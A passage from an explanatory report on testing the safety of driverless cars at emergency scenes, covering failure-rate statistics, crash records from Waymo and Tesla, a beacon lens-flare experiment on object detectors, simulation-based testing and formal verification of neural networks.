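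This alone does not undermine the limit of 1 in 1,000. Random driving brings up new types at their natural rate as long as the mix of scenes stays the same. The record already contains 500 first encounters with a type, and if the car handled all of them, the zero-failure formula puts its failure rate at first encounters below 3/500, or 0.6%. Failures on new types would then affect less than 0.6% of 8% of scenes, or about 1 in 2,000. This estimate is weaker for future driving because common types appear early, so the types still to come are rarer and probably stranger than those the car has handled. The limit also stops applying if the mix changes, for example when the service opens in a new city or the fire department buys different beacons.

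The estimate depends heavily on how the types are defined. If "emergency scene" is a single type, no emergency scene counts as a new type. If the description includes the angle of the truck, the smoke and the position of every cone, every scene is its own type and the estimate is 100%. A useful list separates scenes by the differences that could change the car's behaviour, but developers do not fully know which differences those are.

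### Using what the developer already knows

The figure of 3,000 scenes assumes that the developer has no evidence besides the test drives. Developers usually also have simulations, design reviews and tests of individual parts, and Bayesian statistics can combine these with the driving record. The usual Bayesian method requires a complete prior distribution, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate before the test begins. Few people can justify one, and when failures are rare, the choice of prior can determine the result.

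Conservative Bayesian inference asks for less. The assessor states only a partial belief, for example "I am 90% confident that the failure rate is below this target". The method then searches all the prior distributions that fit the statement and uses the one that gives the most pessimistic result. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, proved what that worst case looks like for road testing. After $n$ trials without a failure, an assessor who began with confidence $\theta$ that the rate is at most $\epsilon$ can claim a rate below $p$ with confidence of at least

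$$\frac{\theta(1-\epsilon)^n}{\theta(1-\epsilon)^n+(1-\theta)(1-p)^n}$$

In the worst case, the car either barely meets the target $\epsilon$ or is slightly too unsafe for the claim to hold. Trials without failures slowly shift belief from the second possibility to the first.

Suppose a developer aims for no more than 1 failure in 100,000 emergency scenes, and an assessor wants to be 95% sure that the car fails in no more than 1 in 1,000. An assessor who starts out 90% confident that the car meets the developer's target needs about 750 scenes without a failure. One who starts at 50% needs about 2,970, nearly the same as in the zero-failure test, and a sceptic who starts at 10% needs about 5,200. Zhao and colleagues found the same pattern for RAND's question. The confident assessor needs 69 million miles and the sceptic 476 million, compared with RAND's 275 million.

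The argument therefore depends on where the 90% comes from. Zhao and colleagues suggest a simple safety subsystem that brings the car to a safe stop, built without machine learning so that engineers can verify it by conventional means. This is reasonable for a fire engine across the lane, since lidar can detect a large solid object without recognising it. It is much less convincing for flares or an officer's hand signals, where the difficulty is understanding what they mean. An assessor might reasonably start at 90% for the fire engine and well below 50% for flares and hand signals.

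With this method, an assessor can give partial credit for miles driven on an older version. Suppose the old software has completed the 69 million clean miles. If the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse, it needs no further testing. At 99% certainty it needs another 19 million miles, and at 80% it needs about 170 million. The new version can need more miles than the old one did because the assessor had a strong belief that the old version had met its target, but has only a weaker belief that the new one is probably no worse.

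It also requires much more driving once a death has occurred. In one of the paper's examples, supporting a claim of about four deaths per billion miles after one death takes 3.9 billion miles, compared with roughly a billion under standard priors. Zhao and colleagues also show that a prior that is the worst case for one question can give over-optimistic answers to another. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) derives the worst case separately for the chance that software will run without failing in future.

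### Learning from near misses

A developer can measure how close the car comes to failing instead of waiting for failures. Suppose the car must confirm the fire engine from at least 90 metres away, and in 300 approaches it did so at an average of 140 metres, with a standard deviation of 15 metres. If the distances follow a normal (bell-shaped) curve, about 1 approach in 2,300 falls short of 90 metres. This estimate requires a tenth of the scenes that the zero-failure test needs.

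However, if the standard deviation is 17 metres instead of 15, the estimate becomes about 1 in 600, which fails the requirement. Three hundred approaches provide very little evidence about the shape of the curve that far from the average.

A deeper objection is that near misses predict failures only if failures develop gradually from them. Fog that slowly cuts the detection distance would produce many late confirmations before it produced a collision. But a detector that finds every truck except those parked at a certain angle gives no such warning. Similarly, a car may ignore an officer's signal without having come close to ignoring one before. Littlewood and Strigini made this point about software in general, whose failures come from particular, non-obvious combinations of events and seldom from excessive measurable stress.

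Developers have published the rate at which human test drivers take over, which is one measure of near misses. Zhao and colleagues accept using its trend for planning but argue against basing safety decisions on it.

### Counting by slice

A single failure rate for all emergency scenes can hide the fact that the cars have rarely encountered a particular kind of scene. Testers can guard against this by dividing the record into slices, subsets that share a named condition, and applying the zero-failure formula to each. The table shows the results for an invented record of 3,000 scenes, all of which the car handled correctly.

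| Slice | Scenes | 95% upper limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| All emergency scenes | 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| At night | 900 | 1 in 300 |
| At night with smoke | 90 | 1 in 30 |
| Officer overruling a traffic light | 60 | 1 in 20 |
| Officer overruling a light, at night with smoke | 3 | 63% |

The last slice makes up only a thousandth of the scenes, so the car could fail at every one of them and still have an overall failure rate of about 1 in 1,000. Whether that is acceptable is a value judgment, and people who rely on the overall average make it without noticing. An officer standing in the smoke would probably want a separate requirement for these scenes.

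Selecting data more carefully can provide more examples of some kinds of scenes but not others. In Hüger's trial with 1,000 driving frames, choosing 200 by risk instead of at random raised the share with people close to vehicles from 15% to 61%. The method could add few examples of glare, because only three of the 1,000 frames showed any, and it picked none of them.

Testers can also fill a slice by staging scenes on a track or in a simulator. They could collect 3,000 examples of an officer in smoke within weeks, but because they would choose the mix of scenes, they would need to reweight the results to estimate the failure rate on real roads, for example by importance sampling. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025) compares testing by chosen scenarios with testing by miles driven and finds that neither is always better.

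### What Waymo's crash record shows

Waymo's crash record is the largest body of evidence on driverless cars. Over 271.3 million driverless miles, Waymo reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers. For crashes with a serious injury or a death, it reports a 95% lower rate.

Waymo takes its own crashes from the reports that NHTSA requires of every driverless operator, and counts them regardless of fault. The human figures come from police reports and traffic volumes in the same areas, for passenger vehicles on surface streets. To make the two rates comparable, Waymo weights the human figures towards the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It also raises the human injury figures, because NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police. Without this increase, the reduction would still be about 74%. Waymo makes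 no such adjustment for crashes in which an airbag went off, and these are down by 82%.

An outside study had similar but weaker results. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research group funded by insurers, examined about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024. It found 68% fewer crashes that drivers must report to the police, according to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026). In Austin, however, Waymo's rate of these crashes was higher than human drivers'. Waymo's own figures for Austin show 84% fewer injury crashes, but they cover a later period and leave out minor collisions.

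The benefit also varies by type of crash. Injury crashes between vehicles at intersections are down by 96%, but rear-end injury crashes are down by only 48%. Waymo counts crashes in which someone hits one of its stopped cars, so the figures include some of the harm caused by stopping badly.

This comparison has no separate category for emergency scenes, and it misses much of what goes wrong at them, such as a car blocking an ambulance without crashing. In early March 2026, a Waymo car held up an ambulance in Austin for about two minutes during a mass shooting. The news article *Waymo 170 million miles safety crashes injuries* notes that such incidents rarely appear in the data that companies must report. The comparison also leaves out crashes in which nothing touched the Waymo car, even if it contributed. It excludes freeways, where a fire engine across a lane is most dangerous. It pools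 every software release, so it cannot show how the current one behaves, and the human traffic data do not allow an adjustment for time of day.

Even the crashes that do count would barely change the average. At one scene per 50,000 miles, Waymo's cars would have met about 5,400 emergency scenes. If they failed at one in 20, fifty times the allowance, and one failure in 20 injured someone, emergency scenes would account for about 14 of the roughly 180 injury crashes in Waymo's record. If the cars had handled every scene perfectly, the reduction would have been 84% instead of 82%, so the average can't show whether they handle emergency scenes very well or very badly.

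To settle the question with road data, Waymo would have to publish how many emergency scenes its cars encountered on a given software release and how many of those they failed to handle. Cruise published a count of encounters with emergency vehicles in 2023, but the calculation also needs the number of failures.

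## Looking for failures by experiment and in simulation

Even a long record of fleet driving may contain only a few emergency scenes of the relevant kind. A tester who suspects a particular cause of failure can test it directly instead of waiting for such scenes to occur. For example, if flashing beacons seem likely to impair a detector at night, the tester can film a parked car in the dark with its beacons off and then on, and compare the detector's scores.

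### A parked car with its beacons on

In *PaniCar*, Feldman, Shams and colleagues (2025) mounted blue and red emergency lights, bought online, on a white Honda Civic and filmed it for 30 seconds through the front camera of a 2023 Tesla Model 3. The lights were off for the first half and on for the second. They then ran four widely used open-source detectors (YOLO, SSD, RetinaNet and Faster R-CNN) on every frame and plotted the confidence scores for the car.

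The scores stayed above 0.9 with the lights off but fluctuated with them on, dipping below 0.4 for YOLO, SSD and Faster R-CNN. In one pair of frames, SSD scored the car at 0.98 with the lights off and 0.03 with them on, which is too low to count as a detection at any practical threshold. The team repeated the test with a smartphone and six other driver-assistance cameras, one from a second car maker and five from makers of dashboard units. The scores fluctuated in footage from all of them, so a single bad camera or network can't explain the effect.

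The likely mechanism is lens flare. Bright light scatters inside a lens and spreads over the picture, which changes the colours of the car's pixels. To check that the beacon was the cause, the researchers pointed a light sensor at a blue one and recorded its brightness for a minute, half of it with the beacon off. A Fourier transform, which splits a signal into its frequencies, showed a peak at about 1.3 cycles a second. The confidence scores of all four detectors had a peak at the same frequency, but only while the beacon was on. It is hard to think of another reason for this match, so the timing is enough to identify the beacon as the cause. An attribution map, which credits an output to particular pixels, might also show where in the frame the flare affects the scores.

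The timing also matters on the road. One cycle at 1.3 Hz lasts 0.77 seconds, during which a car at 30 m/s travels 23 metres. Suppose again that the camera delivers ten frames a second and the tracker needs three detections in a row to confirm the truck. If the truck's score is above the threshold for half of each cycle, the tracker gets three or four detections in a row and confirms the truck, then gets none for the next 12 metres. If the score is above the threshold for only a quarter of each cycle, the tracker gets at most two detections in a row and never confirms the truck.

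Feldman and colleagues ran three common trackers on top of Faster R-CNN. Some trackers can keep following an object through short gaps in detection, but none of these three made up for the lost detections.

Darkness made the effect much worse. The team filmed a grey Ford Fiesta from five metres away ten times, at 15-minute intervals, as daylight faded. With the beacons on, Faster R-CNN's lowest score fell from 0.95 in full daylight to 0.59 in the dark. Slower shutter speeds widened the swings in score and higher light sensitivity narrowed them, while the colours of the car and the beacon made little difference.

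The choice of lights mattered too. The researchers tried 14 flash patterns, seven from each of two sets of lights. In the results shown for Faster R-CNN, the detector still scored the car above 0.9 in 90% of frames with the blue set, but the red-and-blue set pushed a fifth of the scores below 0.4. A developer who lists "emergency lights at night" as a single triggering condition and tests it with only the blue set would conclude that there is no problem.

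### How far the result carries

The experiment used a real Tesla camera, but the detectors were general-purpose networks trained on a public collection of everyday photographs. Tesla has presumably trained its own network on far more night driving. The scenes were also staged, with a stationary camera and an ordinary car in place of a fire engine. The experiment therefore shows that beacons can make common detectors fail to detect a car, but the maker of any particular vehicle on the market would have to say whether that vehicle has the same problem.

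Feldman and colleagues sent their findings to NHTSA and the manufacturers. NHTSA replied that it knew of some driver-assistance systems that had not responded appropriately around flashing emergency lights. Tesla replied that "adversarial modifications to the environment" fell outside its programme for reporting security bugs. The paper is mainly about ordinary police cars parked with their beacons on, though it also discusses attackers who might misuse such lights.

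The researchers also built a remedy called Caracetamol. One network removes the flare from each frame, and a retrained copy of the detector processes the cleaned frame. The original detector still runs on the unaltered frame so that no existing detection is lost, and a final step merges the detections from both. Real night images of beacons were scarce, so the team made training data by adding artificial flashes to about 27,500 night-time driving images. They tested flare removal and retraining together on real YouTube clips.

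| Detector | Average confidence, before and after | Share of detections above 0.5, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 0.50 → 0.71 | 51% → 100% |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.63 → 0.81 | 71% → 95% |
| SSD | 0.49 → 0.56 | 47% → 56% |

The gains are large for two detectors and small for the third, and the contributions of retraining and flare removal vary by detector. For Faster R-CNN, retraining alone reached 0.80, and removing the flare as well added almost nothing. For YOLOv3, retraining alone reached only 0.54 and flare removal alone slightly lowered the score, but the two together reached 0.71. These results are too uneven for a developer to assume that the remedy would work on another network.

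There are two further reasons for caution. All the reported measures concern confidence in detected vehicles, and none counts false detections, so a detector that had become more confident about everything would also have scored better. The flare-removal network was also trained on about 1,000 images from the same YouTube collection as the test clips. Speed is less of a concern, since the extra step increased YOLOv3's processing time from 21 to 26 milliseconds a frame on one of the graphics cards tested.

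### The sixteen Tesla crashes

The experiment began as an attempt to explain real crashes. Between January 2018 and January 2022, sixteen Teslas ran into vehicles at emergency scenes or roadworks while using Autopilot, a driver-assistance system that steers and controls speed under the driver's supervision. Feldman and colleagues describe all sixteen as collisions with emergency vehicles, but according to NHTSA's *Autopilot & First Responder Scenes* (2022), some of the struck vehicles were trucks carrying a crash cushion to protect road crews. The agency counted 15 injuries and one death.

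All the crashes happened on controlled-access highways. In the crashes with video, the scene would have been visible to the driver for an average of 8 seconds before impact. At 30 m/s that is 240 metres, far more than the 90 metres the car needs to stop on a dry road. The forward collision warning sounded just before impact in most of the crashes, and the automatic emergency brakes came on in about half. Autopilot disengaged less than a second before impact on average. So in most cases some part of the car's system had registered the obstacle before impact, but far too late. The warnings do not show whether Autopilot's own perception was late or whether it had detected the obstacle earlier and failed to act.

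In the eleven crashes for which NHTSA had detailed data, none of the drivers took evasive action between five and two seconds before impact, although all had their hands on the wheel.

NHTSA opened its investigation in August 2021. The next month Tesla began sending some cars a software update meant to detect flashing emergency lights in low light, alert the driver and change the car's speed, according to a letter NHTSA (2021) sent the company. The agency asked which events had prompted the update and noted that federal law requires a recall for safety defects, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. asks Tesla why it failed to file recall notices* (2021). Tesla singled out low light, the condition in which Feldman and colleagues later found the worst effects. This suggests that Tesla may have found the same fault, but does not establish it.

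The investigation grew to cover 956 crashes. NHTSA set about half aside, for instance because the data were poor or another driver was at fault. In 211 of the rest, the front of the Tesla struck a vehicle, person or object in its path, and 14 people died. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) reports how long the hazard was visible in 109 of these crashes, and in 59 of them it was visible for at least five seconds. Where the agency could determine the driver's response, 82% of drivers did not brake or braked only in the last second.

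NHTSA concluded from this that Autopilot led drivers to trust it too much and did too little to keep them attentive. NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), which closed the investigation, describes a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of the system and what it could do. The agency acknowledged that the cars had encountered situations that Autopilot could not detect or respond to. It did not publish the perception system's output for any of the crashes.

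In December 2023 Tesla recalled 2,031,220 cars for a software update in line with the diagnosis. NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024) lists the update's five parts, which included larger alerts, stricter attention checks and a one-week suspension of Autopilot for drivers who repeatedly failed those checks. No part changed how the car detects a stationary vehicle. By January 2026 about 99% of the cars had the update, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026).

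NHTSA doubted early on that the update was enough. By May 2024 it had found 20 crashes involving cars that already had the update, nine of them frontal collisions of the same type as before. With the cabin camera covered, its test centre could find no difference in when the warnings started between cars with and without the update.

Nobody outside Tesla can therefore say whether flare from the beacons contributed to the sixteen crashes. The record also gives some reason to doubt that flare was the main cause. NHTSA dropped one early crash from the group because the struck vehicle was parked out of traffic with no lights on. A group that leaves out crashes without lights cannot show that lights raise the risk. The 211 frontal collisions include a Tesla that drove into the side of a turning tractor-trailer, presumably with no beacons involved.

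Tesla could settle much of this with a fairly simple test. It could run the video from each of the sixteen cars through the version of the network that car was using, and check whether the network's output for the parked vehicle rose and fell with the beacons. Neither Tesla nor NHTSA has published such a test.

### Searching a simulated scene

Feldman and colleagues knew which trigger to test. A developer also has to find triggers that nobody suspects, and staging scenes one at a time is too slow for that. A computer can vary details of a simulated scene, such as the truck's angle or the flash rate, run each version and record what the car does.

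If ten numbers describe a scene and each can take ten values, one computer testing a scene per second would need more than 300 years to try every combination. A guided search needs far fewer runs. The tester defines a measure of how close each run came to failure, such as the gap between the bumper and the truck when the car stops. The search starts with a few hundred random scenes, picks those with the smallest gaps, alters them slightly and keeps the alterations that shrink the gap further.

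If a detector fails only when the truck stands at one awkward angle, testers can't foresee the failure from the gap between the car and the truck, or from near misses on the road. The detector's confidence score can be a better guide, because it may fall from 0.9 to 0.6 near that angle while the car still stops normally. Testers can't use this guide when they have no access to such scores, as with some end-to-end networks.

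A search for the worst outcome also tends to turn up absurd ones, such as a scene in which every sensor cuts out for ten seconds. Adaptive stress testing looks for the most probable failure instead. Researchers at NASA, Stanford and elsewhere developed it to test a collision-avoidance system for aircraft, and later applied it to cars. At each time step $t$ of a simulated run, an algorithm chooses a disturbance $x_t$, for example some sensor noise or a pedestrian's next movement. A probability model gives the chance of that disturbance when the scene is in state $s_t$. The algorithm looks for the sequence that solves

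$$\max_{x_1,\dots,x_T}\ \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(x_t \mid s_t) \quad \text{subject to the run ending in a failure}$$

Adding the logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so the solution is the most likely sequence of disturbances that makes the car fail. The algorithm usually finds it by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a numerical reward. The reward is higher for more probable disturbances, and a run that ends without a failure incurs a penalty that grows with the distance by which the car avoided failing.

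Suppose a simulated car can fail to detect the fire engine in two ways. In the first, the detector misses it in 20 successive frames by chance, with an independent 1 in 10 chance in each frame, so the sequence has a probability of $10^{-20}$. In the second, it is dark (a probability of 0.3), the beacons flash slowly (0.05) and the fire engine stands at an awkward angle (0.1), after which the misses are almost certain. That sequence has a probability of 0.0015. Adaptive stress testing would report the second sequence because it is more probable, and it is also the one an engineer can act on.

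The method doesn't need access to the internals of the car's software, so it also works on an end-to-end network. But its ranking of failures is only as good as the probabilities in the model, and someone has to estimate these, such as how often fire engines park at awkward angles. The method also finds only one or a few likely failures and doesn't estimate the overall chance that the car fails.

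### Estimating the failure rate from a biased search

Importance sampling can provide that overall chance. The tester deliberately runs too many dangerous scenes and then corrects for having done so. Let $p(x)$ be the probability of scene $x$ on the road and $q(x)$ its probability in the test. After $n$ simulated scenes, the estimated failure rate is

$$\hat{P} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[\text{failure in } x_i]\,\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}$$

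where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the car fails and 0 otherwise. A failure in a scene that the test includes 500 times too often counts for one five-hundredth.

Suppose one emergency scene in 1,000 combines darkness, a slow flash pattern and an awkward angle, and the car fails in 5% of those scenes and in no others. Its failure rate is then 1 in 20,000. A tester who draws 10,000 scenes at their natural rates will probably see at most one failure. If the tester instead makes half of the 10,000 scenes the dangerous kind, about 250 failures will occur, and each is given a weight of 0.001/0.5, or 0.002, to correct for the oversampling. The estimate is 250 × 0.002 / 10,000, or 1 in 20,000 again, with a standard error of about 6%. Natural sampling would need about five million runs to be as precise.

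The precision depends on the tester having guessed correctly where the failures are, because a small standard error cannot rule out a weakness that the test barely sampled. Each ordinary scene in this test has a weight of about 2, so a single failure among those 5,000 runs would have raised the estimate fivefold. Even if all 5,000 are clean, the zero-failure bound on the failure rate in ordinary scenes is 3 in 5,000, which is twelve times the estimated rate for the car as a whole.

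The weights also depend on road data. If the dangerous combination makes up one scene in 100 instead of one in 1,000, the true failure rate is ten times higher, and simulation will not reveal the difference.

And the formula counts failures in the simulator, which may differ from failures on the road. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, correct for that difference with pairs of real and simulated drives. Let $F_i$ be a measurement from real drive $i$ and $G_i$ the same measurement from a simulation of that drive, and let $G'_j$ come from $k$ further drives that exist only in simulation. The estimate of the real average is

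$$\hat{\mu} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(F_i-\beta G_i\right)+\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\beta G'_j$$

The second term takes the average from many simulations, and the first removes the simulator's error. If the simulator places all other vehicles half a metre too far away, the pairs reveal this error. The number $\beta$ sets how much weight the simulations get, and it shrinks towards zero if they predict the real results badly.

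For driving through intersections, Luo and colleagues had 138 pairs of real and simulated drives and 781 extra simulations. The distance to the nearest vehicle in the real drives had a correlation of 0.995 with the distance in their simulated counterparts. With the simulations, the 138 real drives gave as precise an average as 807 real drives would have given alone. The gain disappears when the simulator is poor. For a four-legged robot whose real and simulated results had a correlation of only 0.07, the basic method did not reduce the number of real tests needed. NVIDIA, whose AlpaSim simulator supplied simulated drives for the research, presents the result as evidence that such simulations can improve real-world validation.

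That is fair for averages, but Luo and colleagues treat rare failures as a separate problem. Suppose $F_i$ is 1 when the car misses a fire engine and 0 otherwise. If the 138 real drives contain no misses, $F_i$ is always 0, so there is no correlation to measure and the method cannot show whether the simulator's misses would also happen in real driving.

### Simulators that generate the scene

In older simulators, artists and programmers build each object by hand. Newer ones reconstruct a scene from recordings of a real drive. The reconstructions can look like photographs, but the picture degrades when the simulated car leaves the recorded path, and it is difficult to add objects that were not in the original scene. A generative simulator is a network trained on large amounts of video. It produces the next few frames in response to the car's steering and braking, so it can show a scene that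 nobody has filmed.

In February, Waymo (2026) introduced its World Model, built on Genie 3, a general-purpose video world model from Google DeepMind. It produces camera and lidar data, and engineers can alter a scene by changing the car's route, moving other road users or typing a description. Waymo's examples include a tornado, an elephant, a broken-down truck facing the wrong way across the road and a drive out of a fire. The company calls the output "hyper-realistic", but its announcement included no measurements of realism and no comparison of failures in simulation with failures on the road.

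NVIDIA published more about its own generative simulator, OmniDreams (2026), which it trained on 21,000 hours of driving. It checked the realism of the single-camera version on 1,000 clips kept out of training. One measure, the Fréchet video distance, compares the overall statistics of generated and real video. A second uses perception networks, running an ordinary detector on the generated frames to check whether vehicles and lane lines appear where the simulator's instructions specified.

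On this test, the real-time version of OmniDreams scored 0.400 for vehicles and a slower version scored 0.378, so NVIDIA lost no quality by speeding it up. To judge how realistic either version is, readers would also need the detector's score on the original recordings, which NVIDIA's summary does not include.

A detector test of this kind gives higher scores to frames in which objects are easy to find. For an emergency scene, the generated frame also has to make the detector fail whenever a real frame would. If the simulator draws a fire engine crisply beneath its flashing beacons, the frame passes NVIDIA's check without reproducing the failure that Feldman and colleagues found. Their results suggest that this failure is hard to reproduce, because the effect varied with the camera's shutter speed and sensitivity, and a model trained on video from many cameras may not match any of them exactly.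 A direct check would be to film a staged car with its beacons on, generate the same scene and compare the detector's scores flash by flash. Neither Waymo nor NVIDIA included such a check in its announcement.

NVIDIA ran four whole driving systems through 501 scenes in both OmniDreams and NuRec, its reconstruction-based simulator, and they ranked in the same order in both. NVIDIA takes this to mean that OmniDreams is "a faithful proxy" for evaluating driving systems. But NuRec is also a simulator, even if it stays close to real recordings near the original route. And three of the four systems were the same model using one, two or four cameras, so almost any reasonable simulator would have ranked those three in the same order.

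### Whether simulated failures recur on the road

The best evidence on this comes from experiments that repeat the same test in simulation and in reality. In *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025) ran hundreds of matched tests with a small model car on indoor tracks, using four arrangements. In the first, everything was simulated. In the second, the real car moved around the track but its software received simulated sensor data. In the third, the software received the real camera picture with virtual obstacles added. In the fourth, everything was real.

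Some failures appeared in one test setup but not in another. Differences in sensor data explained more of this mismatch than differences in the car's motion. The pasted-in obstacles came closest to reproducing the real failures. A model car in a laboratory is very different from a robotaxi on a freeway, but the finding is a concern for anyone who relies on simulation to test perception.

For testing the effect of beacons, a real beacon on a test track is better than a virtual fire engine pasted into the picture, and it costs very little. Light from the virtual engine never passes through the real lens, so the picture contains flare only if the software adds it.

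Engineers in industry report similar problems. *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), a study of testing at several companies, found that practitioners judge a simulator by its purpose, and that one good enough for testing planning may be unsuitable for testing perception. They found lighting, shadows and reflections, among other things, costly or difficult to reproduce. This suggests that a simulator without realistic images can still test whether the car stays stopped after an officer disappears from view, as long as it passes the planner a correct list of objects. Simulation is a much weaker test of whether the camera's detector can find the officer in smoke.

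A simulator can also produce failures that no real car would have. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026), a survey, calls these failures false alarms and warns that engineers can spend time on faults in the simulator instead of faults in the car. It also notes that failures found in simulation may carry over only partly to physical vehicles.

Simulation gives more reliable evidence when it compares two scenes that differ in one respect. *Fail2Drive* (2026), a set of test routes for the open-source simulator CARLA, pairs each unusual scene with an ordinary one at the same place and in the same traffic. If a driving system copes with the ordinary scene but crashes in the unusual one, the change must be responsible, much as the beacons were for the parked Honda. *Fail2Drive* does not claim that its results carry over directly to real roads.

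### Why finding nothing is weak evidence

When testers reproduce a failure with a real car, they have close to conclusive evidence that the car can fail in that scene, even if they found the scene using a flawed simulator. They still do not know how often such scenes occur, but the developer has a specific failure to fix and a test to repeat after the fix.

A search that finds no failures has three possible explanations. The car may be sound, the search may have missed the dangerous scenes, or the simulator may not reproduce what makes them dangerous. Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 50% chance that a detector has a serious weakness to beacons, and a 60% chance that the simulator reproduces flare well enough to expose it. If it does, the search has a 90% chance of finding the weakness. A weak detector would then escape with a probability of $1 - 0.6 \times 0.9$, or 46%. Leaving false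 alarms aside, a search that finds nothing should lower the assessor's 50% to

$$\frac{0.5\times 0.46}{0.5\times 0.46+0.5} \approx 32\%$$

Millions of further runs would barely lower the chance of a serious weakness. Even a search certain to find any weakness the simulator can show would lower that chance only to 29%, because the simulator may not show the weakness at all. Checking the simulated flare against film of a real beacon would help much more. If that check raised the assessor's confidence in the simulator from 60% to 95%, the original search would lower the chance to 13% without any more runs.

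## Proving what a network will output for a set of images

A search can run a detector on millions of images and still miss one that it gets wrong. Formal verification instead calculates what the network can output for every image in a set, including images nobody has run it on. It can prove that all of these outputs meet a requirement, but the proof holds only for that network, set and requirement.

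### A network small enough to check by hand

A verification problem consists of a set of inputs, a network, and a condition that the network's output must meet. A computer program called a verifier tries either to prove that the condition holds for every input in the set or to find a counterexample, an input for which it fails.

Take a toy detector that sees only two pixels, with brightness $x_1$ and $x_2$, each somewhere between 0.4 and 0.6. It computes two intermediate values and a score:

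$$h_1=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2),\qquad h_2=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2-0.5),\qquad s=h_2-h_1$$

The function ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and changes negative numbers to 0. Many image networks consist largely of weighted sums and ReLUs. The score $s$ must always exceed 0.2.

The simplest way to bound the score is interval arithmetic, which carries a lower and an upper limit through each step. The difference $x_1-x_2$ lies between −0.2 and 0.2, so $h_1$ lies between 0 and 0.2. The value of $x_1+x_2-0.5$ lies between 0.3 and 0.7, and so does $h_2$. The score therefore lies between 0.1 and 0.7. The lower limit is too low to prove that the score is always high enough, but it doesn't reveal a failure either. A score of 0.1 would require $h_1$ to be at its highest, which needs $x_1=0.6$, and $h_2$ to be at its lowest, which needs $x_1=0.4$. Interval arithmetic doesn't account for this conflict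 because it bounds $h_1$ and $h_2$ separately.

Better verifiers preserve some of the relation by bounding each ReLU with straight lines. For $z$ between −0.2 and 0.2, ReLU($z$) is never more than $0.5z+0.1$. Putting this line in place of $h_1$ gives

$$s \ \ge\ (x_1+x_2-0.5)-\big(0.5(x_1-x_2)+0.1\big)\ =\ 0.5x_1+1.5x_2-0.6\ \ge\ 0.2$$

The bound has doubled, but the proof still narrowly fails because the score must exceed 0.2. Both calculations are forms of bound propagation, which carries limits on the input through the network to get limits on the output.

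To finish the proof, we can consider two cases. If $x_1 \le x_2$, then $h_1$ is 0 and the score is $x_1+x_2-0.5$, which is at least 0.3. If $x_1 > x_2$, then $h_1$ is $x_1-x_2$ and the score simplifies to $2x_2-0.5$, which is also at least 0.3. The two cases cover every input, so the requirement holds.

Most leading verifiers combine bounding and splitting in a method called branch-and-bound. The verifier first bounds the output for the whole set. If the bound is too weak to prove the specification, it picks a ReLU whose input could have either sign, splits the problem into two cases and bounds each. It keeps splitting the cases it hasn't resolved. It also runs the network on the worst input it has found, to check whether that input really violates the specification. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (Zhang, Bandara and colleagues,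 2025) gives an example where the first bound is −2.1 and a positive bound would have proved the specification. After splitting, the verifier proves two of the four resulting cases, leaves one unresolved and finds a real counterexample in the last, so the network fails its specification.

Only ReLUs whose input has an uncertain sign need splitting. In the toy network, the input to $h_2$ was always positive, so one split was enough. Fifty uncertain ReLUs could require up to $2^{50}$ cases, about a thousand trillion, and a larger input set generally leaves more ReLUs uncertain. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) notes that the exact problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every network.

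Researchers look for shortcuts that speed up verification on typical problems. Zhang and colleagues first check the cases most likely to contain a counterexample, which made verification up to 80 times faster on small photographs. The gains were largest when a counterexample existed. In *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification*, Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026) make several splits at once to skip cases that probably won't give an answer, which saves 17% to 30% of the time on average.

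### Local robustness

For images, the usual input set is a neighbourhood of one known image $x_0$. The network is locally robust at $x_0$ if its answer stays the same for every image $x$ that satisfies

$$\|x-x_0\|_\infty\le\epsilon$$

which means that no pixel value differs from the original by more than $\epsilon$. If $\epsilon$ is 1/255, each value can go up or down by one of the 256 brightness levels in an ordinary digital image. A colour image 32 pixels square contains 3,072 values, so its neighbourhood holds up to $3^{3072}$ different images, a number with more than 1,400 digits. No tester could run them all, and a person could not tell them apart.

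This kind of set avoids the specification problem, because someone labels one photograph and the proof extends that label to its neighbours.

### What verifiers can prove in 2026

VNN-COMP, an annual competition, has compared verifiers since 2020. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that 13 tools took part in 2026, with 3,373 problems in the main track. The organisers ran the tools on rented computers of equal cost, with a time limit for each problem. A tool earned 10 points for a proof or a valid counterexample, scored nothing if it gave no answer, and lost 150 points for a wrong one.

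The winner, α,β-CROWN, from a team at the University of Illinois, settled 94% of the problems, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The runner-up, Vibecheck, settled 92%. Developers at Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding agent. The table shows the winner's results on five groups of image problems.

| Networks | Set of inputs | Proved | Counterexample found | Unsettled |
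|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, an image classifier with 138 million weights | Changes to between one and all 150,528 pixel values | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| A detector for images of 52 × 52 pixels | Limited changes to the pixels | 66 | 0 | 6 |
| Two small vision transformers | Changes of up to 1/255 to every pixel value | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Three traffic-sign classifiers | Changes to every pixel value, up to one of five limits | 0 | 36 | 9 |
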